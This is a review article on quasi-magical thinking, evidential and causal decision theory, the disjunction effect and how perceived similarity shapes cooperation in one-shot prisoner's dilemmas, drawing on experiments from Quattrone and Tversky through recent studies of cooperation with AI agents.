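# Quasi-magical thinking and cooperation with similar others in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas

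## Choosing an act for what it causes or for what it reveals

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the one-shot version they play once, usually as strangers, so neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. Many people still cooperate. One explanation is that they treat their own choice as a sign of what a similar person will choose. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky described quasi-magical thinking, which is acting as if one's choice influenced an outcome without believing that it does. The idea has its background in two earlier experiments, one involving cold water and one on voting, and in a dispute among philosophers over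 whether what an act reveals is a reason to perform it.

### The game and the similarity threshold

Four payoffs define the game. Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, give them their usual names: the temptation T for defecting on a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector, with T > R > P > S. Take T = $10, R = $8, P = $2 and S = $0. A player then earns:

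| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | $8 | $0 |
| **Player defects** | $10 | $2 |

Defecting earns $10 instead of $8 if the other player cooperates, and $2 instead of nothing if the other player defects. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation, meaning that it is better in every case, here by exactly $2. The difference stays the same however likely the other player is to cooperate. If that probability is q, cooperating earns 8q dollars on average and defecting earns 10q + 2(1 − q), or 8q + 2.

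That calculation uses the same q for both choices. A player who thinks the other person reasons similarly may object, because their own choice would then be evidence that the other will choose the same. Let p, the match probability, be the player's estimate of the probability that the other makes the same choice. Cooperating pays $8 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 8p. Defecting pays $2 with probability p and $10 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is 10 − 8p. Cooperating looks better when 16p > 10, or p > 0.625.

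For any payoffs, the condition is Rp + S(1 − p) > Pp + T(1 − p). Gathering the terms in p gives

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

Fischer and Savranevski call the right-hand side the similarity threshold. It is always above one half, because T − S is larger than R − P. A high match probability is easy to confuse with a good opinion of other people, but someone who expects 80% of strangers to cooperate whatever she does has no reason here to cooperate herself. Her own choice has to change that expectation by more than 25 percentage points in this game. At the threshold, she expects a 62.5% chance of cooperation if she cooperates and 37.5% if she defects.

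Philosophers disagree about whether p belongs in the calculation. According to evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news about outcomes, so a player with p above 0.625 should cooperate. According to causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best expected effects and ignore what the act merely indicates. One's own choice does not affect the other player's, so a causal decision theorist uses q and defects, even at p = 0.99, where the expected payoff is $7.92 given cooperation and $2.08 given defection.

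The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A very reliable predictor sets out an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the chooser to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected the chooser to take both. The contents are fixed before the choice. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, just as defecting always yields $2 more than cooperating. But taking only the closed box is a strong sign that it holds $1 million.

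### Cold water and healthy hearts

Newcomb's predictor is hypothetical, and in ordinary life it is hard to find people choosing an act purely for what it reveals. Most acts that indicate something good also help a little to cause it. *Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) mentions jogging in a heat wave, which is evidence of willpower but also slightly improves the jogger's fitness. To study the motive by itself, an experimenter needs an outcome that the act cannot affect.

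*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of link between an act and an outcome. In a causal contingency the act brings the outcome about, while in a diagnostic contingency it is only a sign of the outcome. The paper uses the condition of a person's heart as an example of an outcome that an act can signal without causing.

Thirty-eight undergraduates took part in the first experiment. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) point out in *Self-deception as self-signalling* that it took place at a medical facility, which lent some credibility to an odd cover story. According to the Stanford University News Service, the students believed the research was about how rapid temperature changes affect heart rate after exercise. Each student first held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water until the pain became intolerable. The experimenters then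 told the students that people have one of two types of heart and that those with the worse type fall ill more often and die younger, and backed this up with charts of lifespans. Half the students heard that people with the healthy type can stand more cold after exercise, and the other half heard that they can stand less. Everyone then pedalled an exercise bike for about a minute and put the arm back in the water.

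The design depends on telling the two groups opposite stories. Exercise and practice may well change how long a person can bear cold water, but either should affect both groups in the same direction. If one group holds out longer and the other gives up sooner, the most likely reason is what each was told about hearts. No student could have thought that staying in the water longer would change which kind of heart they had.

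Tolerance shifted in the direction that each group associated with a long and healthy life. According to averages on Dinámicas Grupales, a popular psychology site, students who had heard that tolerance was healthy went from about 35 seconds to more than 45, while those who had heard the opposite began at around 45 seconds and then gave up sooner. If these figures are right, the groups differed by ten seconds before the students were told anything about hearts, and with some nineteen people in each group, part of the change could be regression to the mean. But regression alone would be unlikely to raise the lower group to the level where the higher one began. Later accounts differ on how many students shifted as predicted, from a "majority" in Mijović-Prelec and Prelec to "almost all" in Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of anonymous graduate students' notes.

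According to Exploring Your Mind's *Quattrone and Tversky's Experiment on Self-Deception* (2020), 29 of the 38 students denied having tried to shift their tolerance. About 60% of those 29 concluded that their hearts were healthy.

The denials matter because a sign loses its value once a person knows that she has faked it. If a student realises that she is keeping her arm in the water to look healthy, she learns from the extra seconds only that she wants to be healthy, and people with bad hearts want that too. An evidential decision theorist with that much self-knowledge would have no reason to hold on. The experiment is therefore a poor model of evidential decision theory as philosophers defend it, but it is good evidence that people will put up with real pain, or cut a test short, to get a favourable sign.

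Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the deniers consciously believed they had not tried to shift their tolerance but unconsciously believed they had. The philosopher Alfred Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, sees no need for the unconscious belief. In his view, the students wanted healthy hearts and took a change in tolerance as evidence of one, and this wish and belief together could have led them to keep their arms in the water longer, or take them out sooner, without believing at any level that they were doing so. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that a wish would have to do a great deal to produce this shift. The process would have to register both how long the arm would have stayed in the water anyway and how long it should stay there to suggest a healthy heart. It would also have to create evidence, whereas ordinary wishful thinking only involves interpreting existing evidence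 favorably. Both sides accept that the students were acting on a diagnostic link, which is what matters for the prisoner's dilemma.

Prelec and Bodner turned the motive into a formula. On their account a person choosing an action x maximises

total utility = u(x, θ) + λ Σ V(θ) [f(θ | x) − f(θ)].

Here θ is a trait that the person cannot observe directly, such as sensitivity to cold, and u(x, θ) is the ordinary pleasure or pain of the action. V(θ) is how good it would feel to learn that she has the trait to degree θ, f(θ) is what she believes about it beforehand, and f(θ | x) is what she believes after seeing herself do x. The weight λ measures how much she cares about what the action reveals. If λ were zero, a student would pull her arm out at the same moment whichever story she had heard. The formula also shows why faked signs are a problem. If she interprets her own conduct correctly, f(θ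 | x) already accounts for her wish to look good, and much of the reward disappears. Prelec and Bodner point out that someone who gives 25 cents to charity in order to feel generous has not learned that she is generous.

Two later studies suggest that people escape this discount when they can be unsure how much of their behaviour was up to them. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) ran four experiments in which people tracked dots on a screen. Participants were told to go as fast as possible and that speed indicated above-average intelligence or, in another condition, below-average intelligence. They shifted their speed in the flattering direction only when the feedback on their performance came in vague words rather than precise values. The same three researchers returned to pain in *Effort denial in self-deception*. Women in their first experiment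 changed their pain tolerance to get good news about the future quality of their skin, while their judgments of their own effort shifted in the opposite direction. Pain thresholds suit this kind of denial, as Quattrone and Tversky had suspected, because most people think that heart responses and pain thresholds are outside their control, so a shift does not feel like something they did.

Unlike people in the cold-water experiment, a player in a prisoner's dilemma knowingly picks one of two options and cannot attribute the choice to a reflex. If diagnostic motives affected behaviour only when people could deny choosing it, we could infer little about the game from the cold-water result. But choosing deliberately need not make the choice worthless as evidence in the game, as it does with the heart, because the other player is also deliberating over the same payoffs and may well be moved by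 the same considerations. A player who cooperates because she hopes that a similar person will cooperate can take her choice as some evidence that a similar person with the same hope will do so.

### The voter's illusion

Unlike the cold-water task, voting is plainly deliberate, and its outcome depends on what other people do. It is also puzzling that millions of people take the trouble to vote in large elections, since a single ballot almost never decides one.

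In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave 315 undergraduates a story about an imaginary election. According to Wikisum's notes, each student was to imagine supporting Party A in a country with two parties, each with 4 million supporters, and another 4 million non-aligned voters. One group read that supporters of the two parties would turn out at equal rates, so the non-aligned voters would decide the result. The other group read that the non-aligned voters would split evenly, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win.

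A student's ballot adds one vote in either story, but it is diagnostic of victory only in the story where party turnout decides the election. Suppose a student takes her decision to vote as a sign that other supporters of Party A, who resemble her in outlook, will vote too. If party turnout decides the election, raising her estimate of her party's turnout by one percentage point adds 40,000 votes to the total she expects, compared with the one vote she can cause. If the non-aligned voters decide it, the same inference gives her no reason to expect victory, because the other party's supporters will turn out at the same rate and cancel the gain.

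More students said they would vote after reading that story than after reading that non-aligned voters would decide the election. Quattrone and Tversky called the reasoning behind this the voter's illusion. In Wikisum's notes on their 1988 paper about political choice, it is the worry that if I stay at home, people like me will too, and my side will lose.

"Illusion" is a slightly unfair word for part of this, because supporters of one party do resemble each other. A supporter who knows only that she intends to vote has learned a little about what the others intend. The mistake, if there is one, is to treat that information as influence. Quattrone and Tversky described the students as imagining that they could induce like-minded people to vote. According to Wikisum, students who read that party turnout would decide the election were also more inclined to say that their own decision would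 affect other supporters. They may have sincerely believed this, or they may have been loosely expressing an expectation that others would do the same. Prelec and Bodner, who count voting as what they call magical self-signalling, describe a feeling that one's act causes others to act likewise, which a person can have and still deny believing if asked.

The design does not fully exclude a rival explanation. A single ballot has the same causal weight in both stories, but students may not have seen it that way. "Your party's turnout will decide" sounds like a call to do one's share, so a supporter who reads it may think her own ballot matters more, without considering what it reveals about anyone else.

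In *Two Egocentric Sources of the Decision to Vote* (2004), Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger distinguished two beliefs that could each lead a person to vote. The first is projection, in which people expect fellow supporters to vote if they vote themselves and to abstain if they abstain. Acevedo and Krueger kept the name "voter's illusion" for this belief. The second is a belief in personal relevance, the conviction that one's single vote makes a difference to the result whatever the others do. Projection is a kind of match probability, applied to several million people instead of one other player, and it favours voting only where the turnout of like-minded people decides the result. A belief in personal relevance is a mistake about cause and effect, and someone who holds it could vote enthusiastically while expecting nothing in particular of her fellow supporters.

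Only projection is relevant to the prisoner's dilemma. A player's choice plainly affects what both players earn, so she has no need to exaggerate its importance. It is an open question whether she takes her choice as a sign of what the other player will choose.

None of the students in the second experiment went to a polling station. This is the main complaint of Wikisum's anonymous author, who finds the cold-water study far more persuasive. The complaint is partly fair, because the cold water hurt, while stating an intention to vote in an imaginary country takes no effort and lets people appear public-spirited. A general habit of overstating intentions would inflate the answers to both stories, so it would not by itself explain the difference between them. But the experiment can't show how much actual turnout would differ, if at all, because a motive strong enough to change an answer on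 a questionnaire may be too weak to get anyone to the polls.

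## Cooperation when the other player's choice is unknown

A player can take her own choice as a sign of the other player's only while she does not know what the other player chose. If she knows and still cooperates, she must have some other reason. Comparing how people play with and without that knowledge is therefore an obvious way to look for diagnostic motives. Shafir and Tversky made this comparison in 1992, though their question was more general.

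### The sure-thing principle

They wanted to test the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage made an axiom of decision theory in 1954. According to the principle, if a person would prefer one option to another knowing that an event had happened, and would also prefer it knowing that the event had not happened, she should prefer it when she does not know. People violate this principle in the disjunction effect, when they prefer one option whichever way the event turns out but the other option while the event is unknown. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, demonstrated the effect with a gamble. Participants imagined that they had just taken an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and decided whether to take it again. As Pothos and Busemeyer report in *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory* (2009),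 69% played again after a win and 59% after a loss, but only 36% did so when they did not know the outcome of the first gamble.

In the prisoner's dilemma study, students played a series of one-shot games for real money. They believed they faced a different student each time, but a computer made the other player's moves. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) describes the three versions of each game, which all had the same payoffs. In the first, participants did not know the other player's move. In the second, they learned before choosing that the other player had defected, and in the third, that the other player had cooperated. Participants cooperated 37% of the time when they did not know the other player's move, 3% when they knew the other player had defected, and 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated.

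Cooperation rose from 3% when players knew the other had defected to 16% when they knew the other had cooperated. This looks like ordinary reciprocity, with a few people giving up money to repay a cooperator. Reciprocity cannot explain the further rise to 37% when the other's choice was unknown, because a player who might have defected deserves less than one who certainly cooperated.

Group percentages do not by themselves show that any one person violated the principle, as *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) points out about the gamble. In the prisoner's dilemma study, though, the same people played all three versions, so the rates set a minimum for how often the full reversal occurred, with a participant cooperating under uncertainty and defecting in both other versions. Even if every instance of cooperation with a known defector (3%) and with a known cooperator (16%) came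 from someone who also cooperated under uncertainty, that would account for only 19 points of the 37% cooperation rate under uncertainty. The full reversal therefore occurred in at least 18% of the sets of three.

### Quasi-magical thinking or unfinished reasoning

Shafir and Tversky offered quasi-magical thinking as one explanation. Quasi-magical thinkers "act as if they erroneously believe that their action influences the outcome" (quoted by the economist Peter Hammond in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, 2008), whereas magical thinkers really do believe it. Shafir and Tversky's example is imagining a particular number to influence the roll of a die. A gambler who pictures a six because she believes it helps is thinking magically, but one who pictures it even though she would sincerely deny that it helps is thinking quasi-magically.

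In the prisoner's dilemma, a quasi-magical thinker cooperates as if this would make a like-minded opponent cooperate too, while knowing that it cannot. Hammond connects this with evidential decision theory, which recommends the same choice. But an evidential reasoner only has to regard her choice as a sign of her opponent's. She need not feel, or act as if she felt, that she has any influence over it.

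Shafir and Tversky also gave Newcomb's problem to 40 people, with a fictitious computer program as the predictor. The program supposedly relied on a database of earlier choices, which made it harder to imagine that a choice could affect the prediction. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 26 people (65%) took only the closed box and 14 took both. Shafir and Tversky saw no reason to leave the open box without backward causation, so they attributed the majority's choice to quasi-magical thinking. An evidential decision theorist would make the same choice for a reason she could openly defend. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* also presents two newer studies. In the first, most people again took one box, but in the second, which did more to rule out backward causation, most took both. Some of the 26 may therefore have believed, despite the cover story,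 that their choice affected the prediction, either through plain magical thinking or because they misunderstood the set-up.

Their other explanation, which doesn't involve similarity or influence, is that uncertain people often fail to consider each possibility properly. *Thinking through uncertainty* illustrates this with a repeated gamble. Someone who has won the first gamble may play again because she is already ahead, and someone who has lost may play again to recover the money. Someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason clearly in mind, and declines. Hristova and Grinberg (2010), in *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, describe how the same account applies to the prisoner's dilemma. A player who knows that the other has cooperated defects to get the highest payoff, and a player who knows that the other has defected does so to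 avoid the lowest payoff and to punish. Neither reason is definite when the other's move is unknown. Shafir and Tversky also suggested that a player who knows the other's move considers only one column of the payoff table, while a player who doesn't know it looks at the whole table, where mutual cooperation stands out as better for both than mutual defection.

The rates of 3%, 16% and 37% fit both explanations, as well as evidential decision theory. In the game with payoffs of $10, $8, $2 and $0, suppose a player believes there is a 0.8 probability that the other player's choice will match hers. While she does not know the other's move, she expects $6.40 from cooperating and $3.60 from defecting, so she cooperates. She defects once she learns the other's move, because defecting pays $10 rather than $8 if the other has cooperated, and $2 rather than $0 if the other has defected. She therefore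 shows the complete disjunction effect even though she has thought through every possibility. She can reply to the charge of violating the sure-thing principle that her own choice changes how likely she should think each possibility is.

The gamble is more informative here because it involves no other person's choice. Agreeing to play again is not a sign of having won the first time, and few people would feel that it could cause a win. So if the effect occurs in the gamble, a failure to think ahead is probably enough to produce it. Tversky and Shafir also found that people followed the sure-thing principle once they were aware of what they would prefer after each outcome. The extra cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence of quasi-magical thinking, although these findings don't show that a failure to think ahead explains all of it. A good test would be to prompt players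 in the dilemma to consider what they would do after each possible choice by the other player. A player who had merely failed to think ahead should defect once she sees that she would defect either way, while an evidential reasoner, who already knows this, should continue to cooperate.

### Later prisoner's dilemmas

Later experiments have found the effect less reliably. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked players what they expected the other to do instead of telling them what the other had done. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006), in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects*, report Croson's results as averages over a symmetric and an asymmetric dilemma. Of the players who expected defection, 33% cooperated, compared with 68% of those who expected cooperation and 70% in the unknown condition. Busemeyer and colleagues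 consider this only a minor violation because 70% is barely above 68%. This seems to understate the effect. If half the players who stated an expectation had expected defection, about 50% of them would have cooperated overall, around twenty percentage points less than in the unknown condition.

Most of Croson's players who expected the other player to cooperate did so themselves, whereas hardly any of Shafir and Tversky's players cooperated once they knew that the other had. The games and participants differed, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, a player who only expects cooperation, unlike one who knows the other's choice, can treat her own choice as a sign that the other will cooperate. She may even have based her expectation on her own inclination to cooperate. Croson also found a disjunction effect in a game that was not a dilemma, which is easier to explain by a general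 difficulty with uncertainty than by a wish to induce mutual cooperation.

Li and Taplin (2002), in *Examining whether there is a disjunction effect in prisoner's dilemma games*, returned to telling participants the other player's move and, like Shafir and Tversky, had them play against a computer without knowing it. In Busemeyer and colleagues' tabulation, cooperation was only six percentage points higher when the move was unknown than when the other player had cooperated.

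Busemeyer and colleagues then ran their own version, in which they told participants truthfully that they were playing against a computer. Eighty-eight students at Indiana University each played 40 games for between $5 and $20. Eighteen of the games were prisoner's dilemmas, which used six payoff tables three times each. Participants cooperated 34% of the time when they didn't know the computer's move, 16% when they knew it had cooperated, and 9% when they knew it had defected. Both differences from the unknown condition were highly significant, and the effect was nearly as large as in 1992. This result is harder to explain if people cooperate because they take the opponent for someone like themselves. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that people may feel a similar likeness to a computer program.

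The order of play is a weakness in their design, because the program always showed each payoff table first with the computer's move unknown and revealed a move only the second and third times. If players learned to defect during the session, they would have cooperated less on the later showings regardless of what they knew about the computer's move.

Hristova and Grinberg tested the two explanations more directly. In their first experiment, 33 people played 80 games against a computer, 18 of them prisoner's dilemmas. Half of the dilemmas had round payoffs, such as 100, 90, 40 and 30, and half had awkward ones, such as 106, 94, 41 and 32. The similarity threshold is about 0.58 in both examples, so an evidential reasoner has no reason to treat them differently. The disjunction effect was clear with awkward payoffs, but with round payoffs players did not cooperate significantly more under uncertainty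 than when they knew the other player had cooperated. Eye-tracking confirmed that the round numbers were easier, since players spent less time looking at them.

A second experiment, with 27 people, was identical except that the instructions said the computer had chosen all its moves before the session began. Hristova and Grinberg reasoned that this would weaken any feeling of influence over those moves. Cooperation no longer differed significantly between rounds where the computer's move was unknown and rounds where players knew it had cooperated, even with awkward payoffs. With round payoffs, the difference disappeared.

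Percentage of choices that were cooperative:

| Experiment | Other defected | Other cooperated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3 | 16 | 37 |
| Croson (player's expectation, not the known move) | 33 | 68 | 70 |
| Li and Taplin | 17 | 34 | 40 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9 | 16 | 34 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs | 12 | 11 | 27 |
| Same, round payoffs | 6 | 16 | 20 |
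| Moves chosen in advance, awkward payoffs | 7 | 12 | 21 |
| Moves chosen in advance, round payoffs | 10 | 16 | 14 |

The result for moves chosen in advance might separate quasi-magical thinking from evidential reasoning, but the evidence is weak. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has also acted beforehand, and this makes no difference to an evidential decision theorist. A vague feeling of influence, however, could well fade when a player hears that the other's moves have already been chosen. With awkward payoffs, the gap between cooperation when the other's choice was unknown and cooperation with a known cooperator shrank from 16 points to 9, but both groups were small, and an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without differing between them. Players in the second experiment also spent about a third less time looking at their payoffs, so they may have been playing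 differently in other ways. And a computer that chose its moves before the session may seem less like a fellow reasoner, which would also make an evidential reasoner think its moves were less likely to match their own.

Playing 80 games, as in these experiments, is also very different from meeting a stranger once. Hristova and Grinberg mixed in other kinds of game to discourage strategies suited to repeated play, but they showed players the computer's move after every game. Those moves were random, so an attentive player could have noticed that they were unrelated to her own.

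### The law of total probability

Some researchers drew a more radical conclusion from the 1992 results, which was that classical probability cannot describe how people decide. Their argument starts from the law of total probability:

P(player defects) = P(player defects | other defects) × P(other defects) + P(player defects | other cooperates) × P(other cooperates).

The right-hand side is a weighted average. Shafir and Tversky's participants defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected and 84% of the time when they knew the other player had cooperated. If these are the two conditional probabilities, the defection rate when the other player's choice is unknown has to lie between 84% and 97%, whatever the weights, but the observed rate was 63%.

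Busemeyer and colleagues considered whether people who don't know the other player's move become confused and guess more often. Guessing pulls the defection rate towards 50%, so it could lower the rate to 63%, although about two thirds of players would have to guess if the rest defected 90% of the time. Guessing cannot explain the gamble, where only 36% played again. The researchers instead proposed a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. Each combination of a belief about the other player and an intended action has an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex, and squaring its size gives a probability. When the other's move is unknown, the model adds the amplitudes for the two possibilities before squaring, and they can partly cancel, as waves do. The result is the ordinary average plus an interference term. With equal weights, the average for the 1992 study is 90.5%,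 so the interference term must be −27.5 percentage points to give 63%.

Pothos and Busemeyer developed the model further and argued that a comparable classical model could not reproduce the effect. They claimed only that quantum mathematics suits the behaviour, not that the brain is a quantum device. In both versions, the psychological mechanism is a link that brings a player's belief about the other into line with her own intended action. Busemeyer and colleagues found that the interference disappears without this link. Pothos and Busemeyer describe it as wishful thinking and compare it to the way people adjust their beliefs to suit their actions.

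The supposed violation depends on using the rates from the informed conditions as the conditional probabilities in the formula. Nasu and Maruyama credit Gelastopoulos and Le Mens with the objection that "other defects" in the formula refers to what the other player does, whereas the experiment varied what the participant knew. A participant who does not know the other player's move can be expected to defect 63% of the time, whether the other player defected or cooperated. Both conditional probabilities are then 63%, and so is any weighted average of them.

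This objection does not apply if the formula is about what the player expects the other to do. Nasu and Maruyama reply that the argument then tacitly assumes that every uninformed player is certain either that the other will defect or that the other will cooperate. They drop this assumption and add a group of players who are unsure. Suppose 10% of players are certain of cooperation and defect 84% of the time, 10% are certain of defection and defect 97% of the time, and the remaining 80% are unsure and defect about 56% of the time. The overall defection rate is then 0.1 × 84% + 0.1 × 97% + 0.8 × 56%, or roughly 63%, which is consistent with the laws of probability.

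Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model with three such groups can match any three defection rates strictly between 0% and 100%. This refutes the claim that the data rule out classical probability. It also means that the model would have fitted just as well if uncertainty had made people defect more. The 56% is the number that makes the total match the data, and it could describe people who have not thought ahead, people who are guessing, or evidential reasoners with a high match probability. Busemeyer and colleagues' model has a similar problem because it uses four adjustable parameters to fit three rates.

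Nasu and Maruyama note that the experiments did not measure how often people defect when they have intermediate expectations about whether the other player will cooperate. Measuring this would help show whether unsure players really behave differently. To find out whether these players treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's, an experimenter would also need to know whether their expectations depend on what they choose.

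## Cooperation and the similarity of the other player

People may be led to vote by social projection, which is the tendency to expect others, especially members of one's own group, to think and choose as one does. Voters also seem to project their choice of party. In the 1980 American presidential election, 87% of Democratic voters expected Jimmy Carter to win, while 80% of Republican voters expected Ronald Reagan to, according to survey figures in al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2015), *Evidential Equilibria*.

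The psychologist Joachim Krueger has argued since the early 2000s that projection produces cooperation. He explains the reasoning in *Methodological individualism in experimental games* (Krueger, 2008). A player does not know what the other will do, but she knows that she will probably choose what most people choose. She can therefore predict that others will probably make the same choice she does, whether she cooperates or defects. She cooperates if the match probability is above the similarity threshold. She need not believe that she can make anyone cooperate, or care what the other player earns. Krueger adds that most people strongly expect members of their own groups to act as they do, but have little idea what outsiders will do. If he is right, people should cooperate more within groups than across them.

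Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) write in *Heuristic Trust* that people project more onto similar others, so they expect more cooperation from them and then cooperate themselves. But people who are inclined to defect and project that inclination will expect others to defect too, so stronger projection raises expected cooperation only among people who already lean towards cooperating.

### What one choice reveals about a stranger

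A player's own choice can be evidence about a complete stranger. Suppose she has no idea how often people cooperate in this game and considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Before choosing, she gives a stranger an even chance of cooperating. If she then cooperates, high rates become more likely than low ones, because a person drawn from a cooperative population is more likely to cooperate. Bayes' rule weights each possible rate r by r itself, so the probability that the stranger also cooperates is

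∫ r² dr / ∫ r dr = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, if she defects, the stranger has a 2/3 chance of defecting. In the game with payoffs of $10, $8, $2 and $0, that is just above the similarity threshold of 0.625. She expects $5.33 from cooperating and $4.67 from defecting.

Toma and Woltin (2012), in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, trace this line of thought to the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016), in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, respond to the objection that one person is a tiny sample by arguing that if a single observation carried no information, a sample of any size would carry none either.

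But the result depends on her knowing almost nothing about how other people behave when money is at stake, and few adults know so little. If she has already seen five strangers cooperate and five defect, her own choice is the eleventh observation. The match probability falls to 7/13, or 0.54, and she should defect. In general, after n observations her own choice changes the chance that a stranger cooperates by 1/(n + 3), and cooperating is better in this game only if that change is more than 1/4. A single earlier observation leaves her indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and a second makes defecting better.

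The calculation treats the stranger as a random member of the population, so a player can learn only about the general rate of cooperation from her own choice. But she may know that exactly half of all people cooperate and still think that someone who reasons just as she does will very probably make the same choice. If she has any experience of other people, most of the match probability has to come from something she thinks she shares with this opponent.

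### Twenty friends

In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes how he tried to create similarity between players in a game he ran by letter with twenty friends. He asked each for a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which would count against all nineteen others. Each pair of cooperators would earn $3 apiece and each pair of defectors $1 apiece, while a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. He told his friends that they were all about equally bright. He hoped they would see that equally rational people must reason their way to the same answer, so the only possible outcomes were $57 each if everyone cooperated or $19 each if everyone defected. Hofstadter calls people who reason this way, and rely on one another to do so, superrational.

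Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter quotes had followed his argument. The philosopher Dan Dennett said he would rather buy the Brooklyn Bridge than sell it, Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan flipped a coin.

One defector, Scott Buresh, assumed that the others were thinking the same way he was. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he predicted that a third of them would cooperate, which was close to the true figure of 30%. He then worked out that defecting against such a group would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. Buresh based his prediction on his inclinations rather than his final choice. He treated the proportion of cooperators as fixed whatever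 he did, so his similarity to the others gave him no reason to cooperate.

Hofstadter's payoffs also set a fairly high similarity threshold of 5/7, or 0.71, so the 2/3 that comes from knowing nothing about other people would not have been enough. He had no comparison group, so nobody can say whether his friends cooperated more than they would have with people they thought less like themselves.

### People and machines

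Acevedo and Krueger (2005), in *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared games against human and non-human opponents. According to al-Nowaihi and Dhami, the results indicate that people use evidential reasoning with a human opponent but not with a non-human one. Projection would predict this, since a player has little reason to think that a device decides as she does. This result is harder to reconcile with Busemeyer and colleagues' finding that students who knew they were playing a computer still cooperated more when its move was unknown.

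Another, simpler reason to treat people and machines differently is that one can feel bad about exploiting a person. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had about 200 people in Japan play a single prisoner's dilemma with either another person or an AI agent, and compared them with about 200 Americans from an earlier study. They described the AI as developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. Americans cooperated 49% of the time with a person and 36% with the AI, while in Japan the rates were 41% and 42%. Among the Americans, 59% expected a human partner to cooperate and 51% expected the AI to, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

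Other participants in the same study played a trust game, in which the second player chooses after learning that the first has cooperated. The second player already knows her partner's choice and has no need to infer it from her own, so any difference between human and AI partners must have another cause. Among Americans, 75% of second players cooperated with a person and 34% with the AI. Guilt is a likely cause. Americans who had exploited a cooperative AI in either game rated their guilt at 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while Japanese participants who had done the same averaged 2.5. Someone who cooperates with people but not with machines may therefore be reasoning evidentially about the people, or may just feel free to take advantage of the machines. Acevedo and Krueger's comparison has the same ambiguity.

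### Similarity between strangers

Ilan Fischer, a psychologist who has studied similarity between human players, theorizes that they estimate the match probability from whatever cues are available. Fischer and Savranevski report that in his earlier experiments, beginning with Fischer (2009), cues such as similar personality traits and matching choices led people to cooperate more in a later one-shot game.

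In their own study, 504 students came to the laboratory in pairs. The two sat side by side, separated by a small curtain, and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols recorded a basketball player's hits and misses or coin tosses. The experimenter displayed both students' answers to the last six, so they could see how often they had agreed. The students then went to separate cubicles, played a one-shot game for money, and sealed their choices in envelopes. Before learning the result, they marked on a line how closely the other person's thought processes resembled their own.

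The experimenters randomly assigned each pair to one of eight games. Two were prisoner's dilemmas. Three were versions of chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The other three were versions of the battle of the sexes, in which both players do better by choosing differently but each prefers to be the one who defects.

Percentage of choices that were cooperative:

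| Game | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.61 | Threshold 0.82–0.83 | Rated less similar | Rated more similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | – | 73.6 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 64.5 |
| Chicken | 95.2 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 51.1 | 77.5 |
| Battle of the sexes | 80.0 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 44.8 | 62.0 |

Cooperation fell as the threshold rose in all three games. Because the assignment was random, the payoffs must have caused the difference, but players could have responded to them without considering similarity. The two prisoner's dilemmas differed only in the payoff for mutual defection, which was 4 in the first and 12 in the second. A player who cooperated with a defector got 1 in both, so she lost 3 by not defecting in the first game and 11 in the second. The gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection was 12 in the first game and only 4 in the second. A player who was merely cautious, or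 who wanted to help her partner only if she gave up little by doing so, would also have cooperated less in the second game.

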